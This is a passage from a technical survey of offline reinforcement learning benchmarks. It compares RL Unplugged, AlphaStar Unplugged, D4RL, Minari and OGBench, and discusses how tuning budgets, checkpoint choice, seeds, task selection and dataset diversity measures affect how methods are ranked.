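Gulcehre and colleagues accept that online selection is useful for showing what a method could achieve if the choice of policy were perfect. To the D4RL designers' objection they add that online selection favours methods with more settings to try. Suppose one method has three settings that would earn 900, 500 and 100 on some task, while another earns 600 with any setting. Under online selection, the first method scores 900 and the second 600, but a researcher who had to choose the setting blindly would earn 500 on average with the first and 600 with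 the second.

RL Unplugged therefore labels every task for either online or offline policy selection. Online selection is allowed for five of the control tasks, four of the locomotion tasks, nine of the Atari games and all of the Real-World RL tasks. The other 44 tasks are for offline selection. Where possible, similar tasks, such as inserting a ball and inserting a peg, are split between the two groups to give settings a fair chance of carrying over. For Atari, RL Unplugged ranks the games by difficulty and assigns every fifth one to online selection.

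*RL Unplugged* chose settings for its baselines with what it calls a naive rule. For each method, it found the settings with the best average score on a family's online tasks (the median for Atari) and applied them unchanged to that family's offline tasks. Researchers are free to use a better rule, such as estimating each policy's return from the log. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) studied how to choose among policies, using 210 for each of three Atari games, trained by six offline methods on a fixed log.

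The naive rule is almost the same as D4RL's proposed split between tuning and evaluation tasks, so the two protocols differ less than their reputations suggest. The main difference is that Gulcehre and colleagues followed their own protocol when they produced their first results, while D4RL's designers did not.

### Scores and first results

For Atari, the suite rescales each game's score with

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{policy's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best DQN score} - \text{random score}}$$

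where the best DQN score belongs to the best snapshot of the online agent that generated the data. If a random policy scores 200 points in some game and the best snapshot scores 5,200, an offline policy that scores 4,200 gets 80. A result above 100 means that the learned policy plays better than any snapshot in the log. On D4RL's scale, by contrast, 100 marks a domain expert who may not appear in the log at all. The control and locomotion results are raw returns, with a maximum of 1,000 on the control tasks.

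*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert et al., 2021) lists median baseline scores over all 46 games. Behavioural cloning scored 53.3, and DQN, trained offline without a safeguard, scored 86.2. IQN, an online method that learns the whole distribution of returns, scored 100.8. BCQ scored 107.5, and REM, which randomly mixes several value estimates during training, scored 107.9.

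Ordinary online methods thus came close to methods designed for offline use, probably because, as in D4RL's smallest maze, the data cover most actions. Here they include five complete training histories. Gulcehre and colleagues also found that DQN's score dropped sharply on the 37 offline-selection games, while REM's and IQN's did not, and concluded that DQN is sensitive to its settings. The two groups contain different games, which could explain part of the drop, though REM and IQN were tested on the same two groups.

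Schrittwieser and colleagues then reached a median of 265.3 with MuZero Unplugged, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible future moves. It matched or beat the DQN agent behind the data in 44 of the 46 games. It had no penalty for departing from the data, and its hyperparameters came unchanged from online training, so policy selection was hardly an issue. Few groups can run such comparisons in full. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) estimates that testing its methods on all 46 games would take about 720 days on one Google TPU chip for a single random seed, and reports results on 12 games.

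The control tasks gave a less uniform picture.

| Task | Selection | Behavioural cloning | D4PG | BCQ | BRAC | RABM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | online | 386 | 856 | 445 | 869 | 798 |
| Cheetah run | online | 408 | 308 | 369 | 539 | 304 |
| Humanoid run | online | 382 | 2 | 23 | 10 | 303 |
| Insert ball | online | 385 | 154 | 98 | 56 | 409 |
| Walker stand | online | 386 | 930 | 502 | 829 | 689 |
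| Finger turn | offline | 238 | 714 | 174 | 227 | 433 |
| Fish swim | offline | 444 | 180 | 384 | 222 | 504 |
| Insert peg | offline | 279 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 290 |
| Walker walk | offline | 380 | 549 | 661 | 786 | 651 |

RABM learns to imitate the better recorded actions and then improves its policy while staying close to them. D4PG, which has no such safeguard, did very well on the pole and standing walker tasks but achieved almost nothing on the running humanoid. The humanoid has 21 joints to set at every step, so even 3,000 episodes cover a tiny part of the possible actions, which leaves far more room for the overestimated values described earlier. Simply imitating the recorded actions was among the best approaches on hard tasks like this one.

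The locomotion results followed the same pattern. On one rodent task, RABM scored 599, behavioural cloning 326 and D4PG 17. Gulcehre and colleagues could not get BCQ or BRAC to work there and left them out, saying they did not know whether the methods or their own code caused the failure.

### What is random in the suite

RL Unplugged contains more randomness than D4RL, from two sources. The Atari simulator uses "sticky actions", meaning that at each step the game has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one. The Real-World RL suite adds randomness only in the data recorded under what Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the easy combined challenge, and the rest of its data comes from unaltered versions of the tasks. The locomotion simulators are deterministic.

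The easy combined challenge adds several disturbances at once:

- The simulator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both actions and observations.
- With probability 0.01, a sensor sticks at its old value or drops out for one step.
- A physical parameter of the robot varies within a narrow range, for example between 0.9 and 1.1 in the cartpole task.
- Actions and observations arrive 3 steps late and rewards 10 steps late, and the state includes 10 extra dimensions.

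Delays and extra dimensions make the task harder without making it random. Sensor noise and failures change the policy's observations. Only action noise and the changing physical parameter directly alter what happens next.

Together, these mild disturbances cut online D4PG's return from 983 to 514 on the walker and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. DMPO, the method meant to generate the data, scored 1.3 on the humanoid, too low for its logs to be useful. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore left the humanoid out of their own offline test, although Gulcehre and colleagues list it among the four tasks with combined-challenge data. Of the other three tasks, an offline method called critic-regularised regression learned something useful only on the quadruped.

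A learner can thus face aleatoric uncertainty in RL Unplugged, but the benchmark includes nothing like the patient with a one-in-ten chance of a bad reaction. Sticky actions and symmetric noise disturb every choice in much the same way, and no task offers a choice between a safe option and a risky one with a higher average return. The Atari setup also clips each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so the learner cannot distinguish a large loss from a small one. The score is an average return, as in D4RL.

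Several of the RL Unplugged researchers later made small datasets that deliberately vary randomness. According to *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), they recorded data on three simple tasks twice, once normally and once with a random action replacing the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Random actions also widen the range of behaviour in a dataset, so comparing the two versions does not separate the effect of randomness from the effect of coverage.

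### Side by side with D4RL

| | D4RL | RL Unplugged |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | People, planners, hand-written controllers, imitators and policies trained online | Agents trained online |
| Observations | Mostly positions and speeds; images in CARLA | Images in Atari and locomotion; positions and speeds elsewhere |
| Actions | Continuous | Discrete in Atari; continuous elsewhere |
| Partial observability | CARLA | Locomotion, and delayed or faulty sensors in the combined challenge |
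| Randomness | Little, as its designers admit | Sticky actions in Atari; noise and changing physics in the combined challenge |
| A score of 100 | Domain expert or estimated maximum | Best DQN snapshot (Atari only) |
| Tuning | Separate tuning tasks in four of seven domains | Every task labelled for online or offline selection |

Gulcehre and colleagues contrasted their suite with D4RL by saying that all of D4RL's tasks are fully observable. This is true of the D4RL domains that most researchers use, but not of CARLA.

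RL Unplugged suits researchers who want images, discrete actions or tasks that require memory, while D4RL suits those who want logs from different kinds of sources. *Guardian* (2025) still uses RL Unplugged, but many recent studies use newer collections. *RobustRLlib* (2026) takes its offline data from Minari where possible, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) runs all its experiments on OGBench, a benchmark originally made for learning to reach goals.

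### Human data from StarCraft

Fu and colleagues objected that RL Unplugged, like earlier test data, comes entirely from agents trained online, so success on it can give a misleading sense of progress. Every dataset in the suite does come from such agents. An agent learning online tries actions in order to explore, and its data includes its mistakes at every level of skill. Data from a hospital ward is not produced this way. D4RL's running-robot data has the same weakness as RL Unplugged.

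Three years later, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues at DeepMind addressed the objection in *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a benchmark built from recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources and fight over a map they can only partly see. They started with about 20 million public games and kept those played on certain versions of the software between players in the top 22% of the rankings. This left about 1.4 million games, mostly by amateurs, or 2.8 million episodes, one from each side of each game. A player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so no log could cover them. Most of the randomness comes from the opponent.

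Methods that had done well on the smaller suites often failed here. Offline Q-learning never beat the game's "very hard" built-in opponent. BCQ and three other methods based on action values won 83% to 84% of their games against it, no better than behavioural cloning. The full version of MuZero Unplugged, which had done very well on Atari, ended up choosing only a few actions whose values it overestimated.

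The methods that worked were more cautious. They first estimated how often the human players won from each position in the recorded games, then used those fixed estimates to improve on the imitated policy. Because they never estimated the value of their own changing policy, they avoided the bootstrapping that spreads errors. The best method won 98% of games against the built-in opponent, compared with 88% for behavioural cloning. All of them remained far weaker than the original AlphaStar agent, which had also trained online.

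Mathieu and colleagues also compared training sets. An imitator trained on all the games won 84% of the time, while one trained only on the 64,894 episodes by the strongest players, a smaller and less varied set, won 65%. Training on all the games and then briefly on the strongest players' victories raised the win rate to 89%.

AlphaStar Unplugged addresses the criticism about the source of the data, but it does not show how much that source matters. StarCraft also differs from Atari in its number of actions, its opponents and its rewards, which depend only on who wins, and any of these differences could explain why MuZero Unplugged failed. The benchmark's tuning rules are less strict than those of RL Unplugged, because researchers may run policies against the built-in opponent while choosing hyperparameters.

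*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes another approach to realistic data. It includes models of plasma behaviour fitted to records from DIII-D, a real fusion device, along with synthetic datasets for training. Because the records come from only one device, it is unclear whether a ranking of methods on this benchmark would hold for another machine.

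## Tuning, scoring and ranking methods fairly

Researchers comparing methods choose which of several hyperparameter settings to keep, when in training to score the policy, how many episodes and random seeds to run, and which tasks to average over. Any of these choices can change which method ranks first, even on a single benchmark, and papers often don't report all of them.

### Tuning in the test simulator

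Because later papers largely ignored D4RL's split between tuning and evaluation tasks, their scores rest on very different amounts of testing. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, separate four problems that papers often treat as one:

- In zero-shot offline RL, the researcher trains one policy and deploys it.
- With selection before deployment, the researcher trains several policies, runs them for a limited number of episodes and deploys the best.
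- With selection after deployment, the researcher deploys one of several policies and switches between them as results come in.
- In offline-to-online RL, the deployed policy continues to learn.

Jackson and colleagues argue that many published scores belong to the second problem, with no limit on the number of episodes.

A single setting can decide how a method ranks. *Preserve Support, Not Correspondence* (Mu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method whose policy network proposes K candidate actions per state during training, with K normally 16. In OGBench's largest ant maze, the default version succeeded 3% of the time, which put it in the lower half of the table. The researchers then tried other values on one of the maze's five tasks, chose K = 1 and used it for all five. Success rose to 45%, give or take 24 points, which put the method in first place, ahead of the best competing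 method at 26%.

Many papers also use different hyperparameter values, or different ranges of values, for each dataset. Jackson and colleagues object that this amounts to proposing a new method for each task. They define a method as an algorithm together with a range for every hyperparameter, and the ranges must stay the same across datasets.

### Counting the test episodes

With that definition, Jackson and colleagues measure how well a method performs after a given amount of tuning. Their procedure has five steps.

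1. Draw 20 settings at random from the method's range and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy in the simulator for many episodes and store all the returns.
3. Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random and simulate a researcher who has to choose among them by running one episode at a time.
4. After each episode, find the policy that looks best so far and record its true average return.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 500 simulated searches, and average the results.

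The simulated researcher in step 3 chooses which policy to run in each episode using UCB (upper confidence bound), a bandit algorithm, which is a method for repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. UCB picks the policy whose average return so far plus a bonus is highest. In the textbook version the bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of episodes so far and n is the number run with that policy. The bonus is larger for rarely tried policies, which gives them another chance. The result is a curve of score against the number of test episodes.

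Two methods can swap ranks along this curve. Suppose success on a task scores 100 and failure scores 0. Method A succeeds in 70% of episodes with any setting. Method B has two settings, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. A researcher who cannot test anything picks one of B's settings at random and gets an average score of 60.

If the researcher can run one test episode for each of B's settings, the better setting wins outright when it succeeds and the other fails, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two tie with a probability of 0.44, and a coin toss then picks the better one half the time. The researcher finds the better setting with a probability of 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, so the expected score is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68. The table extends the calculation to larger budgets of test episodes, split equally between the two settings.

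| Test episodes in total | Chance of finding B's better setting | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 70% | 70 | 68 |
| 4 | 79% | 70 | 72 |
| 10 | 91% | 70 | 76 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70 | 80 |

A conventional results table prints only the bottom row, where B wins. Someone who can afford two test episodes should choose A.

Jackson and colleagues applied the procedure to ten earlier methods on nine D4RL datasets, and no method did well on all of them. ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC, ranked first at some budget on five datasets, and IQL on four. Outside the running-robot tasks, the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth or beat behavioural cloning on any dataset. All three had originally been tested only on simulated running robots.

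More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. Among ReBRAC policies trained on Hopper's medium data, Jackson and colleagues found a cluster, which they call distractor policies, with a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy scores 80 in every episode, while four others score 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. Picking one of the five at random gives an average score of 72. If the researcher instead tests each policy for one episode and picks the highest scorer, the steady policy is chosen only when all four others score 40, a chance of 1 in 16. The average then falls to about 70.6. Further episodes would correct the mistake, but the researcher may not be able to run enough of them.

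Jackson and colleagues took each method's range of settings from its original paper. The researchers who proposed the method had usually chosen that range by experimenting on D4RL, and the budget doesn't include those simulator runs. A similar problem affects TD3-AWR, the new method that Jackson and colleagues then proposed, which combines ReBRAC with IQL's way of weighting recorded actions. It beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets, but they had chosen its two ingredients because those had done best on the same nine datasets.

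Some later work has taken up the protocol. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method reached an 80% success rate on one maze task after 35 test episodes and 84% after 200, so most of the performance was available after few episodes. Other 2026 papers limit tuning in simpler ways. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes on two tasks per domain with four seeds each. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses one configuration for a whole domain, but it takes that configuration from IQL and a related method, and the IQL paper had reported results on the same D4RL domains.

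### Tuning without a simulator

A stricter alternative is to choose a policy using only the log, as RL Unplugged requires for most of its tasks. Paine and colleagues trained 2,560 policies in an early study of this problem. According to Omi and colleagues, Paine's team found that fitted Q evaluation, which learns a value function for a finished policy from the log, could often rank the policies correctly.

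*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies their procedure to policies that decide how long to hold buses at stops to keep the gaps between them even. The researchers trained policies with many settings on records of buses running without such control, then compared each policy's estimated value with the return it actually earned. Policies that had learned nothing useful had low estimates as well as low returns. Offline estimates can therefore identify failed policies, which is easier than finding the best of several good ones.

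When some testing is possible, choosing a policy by testing the candidates usually works better than choosing by offline estimates. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches with a budget of 160,000 simulator steps. Choosing by offline estimates typically gave lower scores than dividing the steps equally among all the candidates and keeping the best. Equal division could also fail with many candidates and a small budget, because each policy would get too few episodes for a reliable comparison.

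### How many settings to try

Tuning requires training a policy for each setting, as well as running test episodes. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU hours to train 162,864 policies with ten methods. For most pairs of method and dataset, they tried 200 settings, then checked how few would have given the same answer.

On tasks with continuous actions, most of the gain in score came within the first 25 to 50 hyperparameter settings tried, but the ranking of methods took longer to settle. On Atari games, where actions are discrete, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 settings, even though scores kept rising.

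Tuning can also reverse a published ranking. Omi and colleagues ran five earlier methods on 49 datasets with the original code and recommended settings, then compared the results with those of versions they had tuned themselves. BCQ ranked above IQL with the recommended settings but below it after tuning.

Choices in the code matter as much as the named hyperparameters. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested 20 such choices on D4RL's nine standard running-robot datasets. Critic-regularised regression, which imitates recorded actions in proportion to their estimated value, scored 525.2 in total. Better choices, chiefly two value networks instead of one and an extra normalisation step, raised its score to 702.3, above IQL's 692.4. Any one of five changes lowered IQL's score by more than 100 points. When a new method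 beats an old one by 5%, the difference may therefore come from a more careful implementation.

### Best score, last score

Researchers usually evaluate a policy many times during training. Some report the last score and others the highest, which is biased upwards even if the policy's true score never changes. For example, if the true score stays at 50 and each evaluation has a random error of about 10 points, the highest of 20 evaluations will be about 69 on average.

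Kang and colleagues found that TD3+BC's total score on the nine running-robot datasets was 737.8 if they took its best score on each, but only 597.7 if they averaged its last few evaluations. The averaged total put it sixth of nine methods. The best-score total is higher than any method's averaged total, so a table that used best scores for TD3+BC and averages for the other methods would rank it first. Kang and colleagues recommend averaging the last few evaluations, because this also penalises a method whose score swings up and down.

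Papers differ on which checkpoint to score. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report the best checkpoint for each of three seeds, noting that several methods can collapse late in training on narrow data, so the last checkpoint understates what they achieved. They acknowledge that these scores are optimistic and should not be compared with last-checkpoint results. Omi and colleagues, who use mostly the same collection, score the final checkpoint. The choice depends on what the table is for. A best-checkpoint score shows that a method can learn from the data, but a hospital with no simulator would not know when to stop training, so a late collapse counts against the method there.

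### Episodes, seeds and copied numbers

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a common convention of 10 test episodes for the running robots and 100 for other D4RL tasks. On tasks such as AntMaze, where each episode either succeeds or fails, the score of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 5 points over 100 episodes and 16 over 10. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that AntMaze evaluation is also noisy because the goal's exact position varies slightly between episodes and the robot cannot observe it.

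Running more episodes makes the estimate for one trained policy more precise, but training again with a different random seed may produce a very different policy. Jackson and colleagues trained each of their ten methods five times on 15 running-robot datasets. On Hopper's medium dataset, ReBRAC scored 101.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8 across seeds, while SAC-N, which uses a large ensemble of value functions, scored 75.2 with a standard deviation of 36.0. Three seeds would give a poor estimate of SAC-N's average. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) runs 500 test episodes per task and computes its error bars over those episodes. The error bars are about 1 point on the same dataset, but they do not include the variation between training runs.

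More seeds cannot make up for a poor search over settings, however. Omi and colleagues compared how much scores varied between settings and between seeds in 731 combinations of method and dataset. Scores varied more between settings in 92% of the combinations, or 83% after they removed extreme settings. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. This suggests using the first runs to try settings and the rest to repeat the best few with new seeds.

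Papers also reuse older methods' scores from earlier versions of a dataset. The diffusion-planner paper lists behavioural cloning at 29.0 on Hopper's medium data, the score from D4RL's first experiments. Kang and colleagues measured 56.8 on the corrected v2 data, and Jackson and colleagues measured 55.7. Comparing a new method with the old score would overstate its improvement over behavioural cloning by about 27 points.

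Finally, the researcher must combine scores across tasks into one number. Suppose one method scores 0, 50, 60 and 300 on four tasks and another scores 70 on each. The first has a higher mean, 102.5 compared with 70, because of its score of 300. Omi and colleagues use two summaries that are less affected by such outliers. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest, which gives 55 for the first method and 70 for the second. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target, with no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 100, the gap is 47.5 for the first method and 30 for the second.

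### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

Researchers who handle all of this carefully can still reach opposite conclusions if they test on different tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* measured this effect on RL Unplugged, using published scores of seven baseline methods on its Atari games and control tasks. It ranked the methods on each task and used Kendall's τ to compare each ranking with the one based on the overall score. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

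The average was about 0.49 for Atari and 0.54 for the control tasks. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so the ranking on a typical Atari game matched the overall ranking on about 16 pairs and reversed about 5. The mean and the median over tasks also gave different rankings. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the scores on individual games. Even so, someone choosing a method for one particular task cannot rely on the overall winner.

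Kang and colleagues compared the suites at a time when researchers who tested on D4RL tended to ignore methods developed on RL Unplugged, and vice versa. They rewrote eight methods in one framework and ran them on 20 D4RL datasets and 6 of RL Unplugged's control tasks. The table shows the methods' total scores on the running robots and the control tasks, with "+" marking versions that Kang and colleagues improved. Onestep RL learns the value of the behaviour policy and improves on it once.

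| Method | D4RL running robots (sum of 9 normalised scores) | RL Unplugged control (sum of 6 returns) |
|---|---|---|
| CQL+ | 717.9 | 2,076.6 |
| Critic-regularised regression+ | 703.9 | 3,000.3 |
| IQL | 690.2 | 3,076.9 |
| Onestep RL | 675.6 | 2,038.4 |
| TD3+BC | 597.7 | 2,425.7 |
| Behavioural cloning | 469.6 | 1,730.4 |
| MuZero Unplugged | 140.2 | 3,159.5 |
| Soft actor-critic | 91.1 | 3,089.7 |

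MuZero Unplugged and soft actor-critic, the two methods without a safeguard against unfamiliar actions, came last on D4RL and first on RL Unplugged. CQL+ ranked first on D4RL and sixth on RL Unplugged. Kang and colleagues attribute the change in rankings to the data, since RL Unplugged's logs hold whole training histories and most of D4RL's come from one or two fixed policies. They suggest that strong pessimism makes poor use of the rare good episodes in training histories.

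MuZero Unplugged's D4RL scores support this explanation. It earned 112.6 of its 140.2 points on the three medium-replay datasets, the only ones of the nine that hold an agent's training history. But Kang and colleagues gave MuZero a much smaller network than its inventors had used, which may have lowered its scores on both suites. They recommend starting with IQL and critic-regularised regression, because these did well on both suites.

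Many papers report results on no more than a dozen datasets. Omi and colleagues measured how often a small benchmark would produce a different winner from their full set of 57 continuous-control datasets. They drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes. The winner differed on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap in 24.7% of subsets of 10 datasets, 23.8% of subsets of 12, 20.8% of subsets of 15 and 15.5% of subsets of 20. With 25 datasets the rate was about 10%.

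They also searched their random subsets for ones that favoured particular methods. With 10 to 12 datasets, they could put ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ clearly first. ACT imitates short sequences of actions, and Decision Transformer predicts actions from a target return. A researcher could end up with a favourable set without cheating, by dropping tasks on which a new method "doesn't work yet".

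Rankings also changed with the source of the data. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by source: human operators, scripted controllers, trained agents, cloned policies, and planners combined with trained agents. Kendall's τ between the rankings from two sources averaged about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. IQL did best on data from trained agents, BCQ on scripted data and ACT on human data. Four of the five groups contain only 4 to 8 datasets, so the best method for each source is uncertain. Still, the low agreement is a reason to doubt that a ranking on logs generated by agents would hold for hospital records.

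Simple imitation did surprisingly well in this study. On Atari, behavioural cloning restricted to the best episodes beat every other method. The scoring may have helped, because the optimality gap gives a policy no extra credit for doing far better than the average episode in its data.

### Tasks that no longer separate methods

A benchmark task is saturated when most reasonable methods score about the same on it, near the highest score anybody expects. Saturated tasks are useless for ranking methods, and so are tasks on which every method fails. The D4RL datasets now include both kinds, along with some that still distinguish methods well.

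Younis and colleagues ran six methods on the versions in Minari: behavioural cloning, cloning of the best 10% of episodes, TD3+BC, CQL, IQL and AWAC, which imitates recorded actions weighted by their estimated advantage. The hand and ant-maze rows in the table come from regenerated D4RL tasks, and the Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah rows from Minari's newer running-robot data.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | Lowest of six | Highest of six |
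|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 94.5 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 105.6 | 50.0 | 108.5 |
| Hand moves ball, human | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Hand opens door, human | 6.0 | 0.4 | 13.9 |
| Hand twirls pen, human | 56.9 | 0.4 | 77.3 |
| AntMaze large, play | 20.0 | 20.0 | 86.7 |
| AntMaze large, diverse | 16.0 | 6.7 | 26.7 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, imitation did as well as any other method, so the rewards made almost no difference. Methods differ on HalfCheetah's expert data only because TD3+BC and CQL did very badly where imitation did well. The large ant mazes and the pen still show real differences between methods. These are best-checkpoint scores from three seeds, so a gap of 60 points is meaningful but a gap of a few points is not. The regenerated ant mazes are easier for imitation methods than the originals. On the large maze with play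 data, Kang and colleagues recorded 0.0 for behavioural cloning with the original dataset, while Younis and colleagues recorded 20.0 with the regenerated one.

D4RL's own running-robot data is only partly saturated. Jackson and colleagues found that seven of ten methods, including behavioural cloning, scored between 108 and 115 on Walker2d's medium-expert data. On HalfCheetah's medium data, scores ranged from 42.5 for behavioural cloning to 72.8 for MOPO, well short of the expert. Scores on Hopper's medium data ranged from 3.1 to 101.8, but part of that spread comes from tuning. CQL scored 7.6 there in Jackson and colleagues' version, while the improved CQL of Kang and colleagues scored 69.1.

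An average over a domain can hide the fact that a few tasks supply most of the score. Mu and colleagues list ten earlier and current methods, plus a tuned variant of their own, on the 12 robot-hand datasets. The averages run from 48 for behavioural cloning to 59 for ReBRAC, a method from 2023, and none of the newer methods exceeds 53. The IQL scores from Younis and colleagues explain why the averages are so close. The four expert datasets supply 70% of IQL's total over the 12, the two remaining pen datasets supply 22%, and the other six, where the robot learns from human or cloned data to open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball, supply 8%. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* leaves out the ball task because its own method and all earlier ones score close to zero on it.

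Five of the eleven entries in Mu and colleagues' table average between 78 and 84 on D4RL's six original ant-maze datasets. The best averages on OGBench's larger mazes and harder puzzles are between 11 and 45, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But scores on OGBench's simplest block-moving tasks are starting to saturate too, with six of the eleven entries between 91 and 98.

### Whether to keep the old suites

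In November 2026, Younis and colleagues still called D4RL the default benchmark for offline RL. One reason is that a new method tested on it can be compared with six years of earlier results. Experiments on D4RL can also take little compute. Jackson and colleagues can train IQL for a million updates in 4 minutes on one GPU, so training all 20 of their policies on each of nine datasets would take about 12 hours. Few groups have the compute to repeat the search by Omi and colleagues. Old tasks are also useful for checking new code, since a version of IQL that fails on Hopper almost certainly contains a bug.

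Scores are less comparable across papers than they seem, because papers differ in dataset version, tuning budget and choice of checkpoint. A score of 100 also means something different in Minari, where Younis and colleagues report that their expert earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. Long use of a benchmark also shapes the methods tested on it. *The Benchmark Lottery* warns that researchers design each new method knowing how earlier ones did on the same test, so part of the progress may be specific to that test. It also notes that studies of image-classification benchmarks found less of this effect than theory had suggested. In offline RL, the failure of the three model-based methods outside the running-robot tasks suggests that the effect is real.

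Old suites may also reward the wrong abilities. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Less Is More* that strong results come from datasets with millions of steps, while real deployments usually offer much smaller logs that cover fewer situations. They report gains of up to 30% over earlier methods, especially on small datasets, a difference that would largely not show up on the full-size standard tasks.

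As a compromise, Jackson and colleagues propose keeping D4RL but using a wider and more selective part of it. Their nine datasets are one each from Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, three for the pen, and one each from the kitchen, the large Maze2D and the large AntMaze. They chose tasks on which methods score neither zero nor perfectly. Most of the choices fit the later evidence, but four of the six methods that Younis and colleagues tested scored between 110 and 119 on the pen's expert data, so that dataset could be dropped. Nine datasets are also fewer than the smallest subsets that Omi and colleagues studied, and those subsets gave a different winner from the full benchmark about a quarter of the time.

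## Measuring the diversity of a dataset

Rankings of methods change with the data, so researchers need more precise descriptions of a dataset than "medium" or "diverse". "Diverse" is the more confusing label because people use it for four properties.

- Wide coverage means that the log contains many states and several different actions in each. Hospital records in which similar patients received one, two or three units have wider coverage than records in which everybody received two.
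- Mixed behaviour policies means that several people or programs, who act differently, produced the log.
- Mixed quality means that the log contains good, mediocre and bad episodes.
- Mixed tasks means that a log or a suite includes different goals, games or robots.

A dataset can have one of these properties without the others. A single random policy may visit many states but do badly in every episode. Policies can also behave differently and be equally good. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer, Radler and colleagues, 2021) trained five experts on MountainCar, a game where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The experts drove in visibly different ways, and one never coasted. The 46 Atari games in RL Unplugged are a diverse set of tasks, but a learner normally trains on data from one game at a time.

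Random behaviour can give narrow coverage. In MountainCar, a car that accelerates at random stays near the bottom of the valley. One random log of 100,000 steps contained 3,315 different state-action pairs, while a log from an expert that acted at random a fifth of the time contained 14,669. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports the same effect in ExORL, a collection of logs from agents that explored without a task. Random actions gave low state diversity there, while an agent that sought out states its own model predicted badly gave high diversity.

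### Trajectory quality and state-action coverage

Schweighofer and colleagues proposed one number for how good a log's episodes are and another for how much of the environment the log contains. Trajectory quality (TQ) is

$$\mathrm{TQ}(D) = \frac{\bar g(D) - \bar g(D_{\min})}{\bar g(D_{\text{expert}}) - \bar g(D_{\min})}$$

where ḡ(D) is the average return of the episodes in dataset D. D_min comes from a random policy and D_expert from the best policy found by online training. This is D4RL's normalised score without the factor of 100, applied to the log instead of the learned policy.

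State-action coverage (SACo) is

$$\mathrm{SACo}(D) = \frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{ref}})}$$

where u(D) is the number of different state-action pairs in the log. D_ref is a reference log of the same size from the same environment. Schweighofer and colleagues used the replay log, the full training history of an online agent, because they assumed that it would be the most varied.

Suppose a walker starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the opposite corner. It can try to move up, down, left or right, and walking into a wall leaves it where it was. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 20 steps. The eight squares other than the goal, with four actions each, give 32 possible state-action pairs.

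An expert log of 60 steps contains 15 episodes, all following the same four-step route. A random log of 60 steps contains four episodes of 20, 20, 12 and 8 steps, and happens to include 24 different pairs. We also assume that the random policy's average return is −15 and that a replay log of 60 steps contains 20 different pairs.

| | Expert log | Random log |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −4 | −15 |
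| Different pairs | 4 | 24 |
| TQ | (−4 + 15) / (−4 + 15) = 1 | (−15 + 15) / (−4 + 15) = 0 |
| SACo | 4 / 20 = 0.2 | 24 / 20 = 1.2 |

Coverage can be above 1 because the replay log is not always the most varied. In a small grid game with a strip of lava, one random log held 1,842 different pairs, while the replay log held 1,368.

Researchers can use the two measures to identify misleading dataset labels. Schweighofer and colleagues generated five "expert" logs for CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole and earns a point per step, up to 500. The logs' average returns ranged from 109 to 499, so their TQ ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. One "expert" log for a simplified Space Invaders had a lower average return than random play (2.28 against 2.83) and contained only 8,163 different state-action pairs in 2 million steps.

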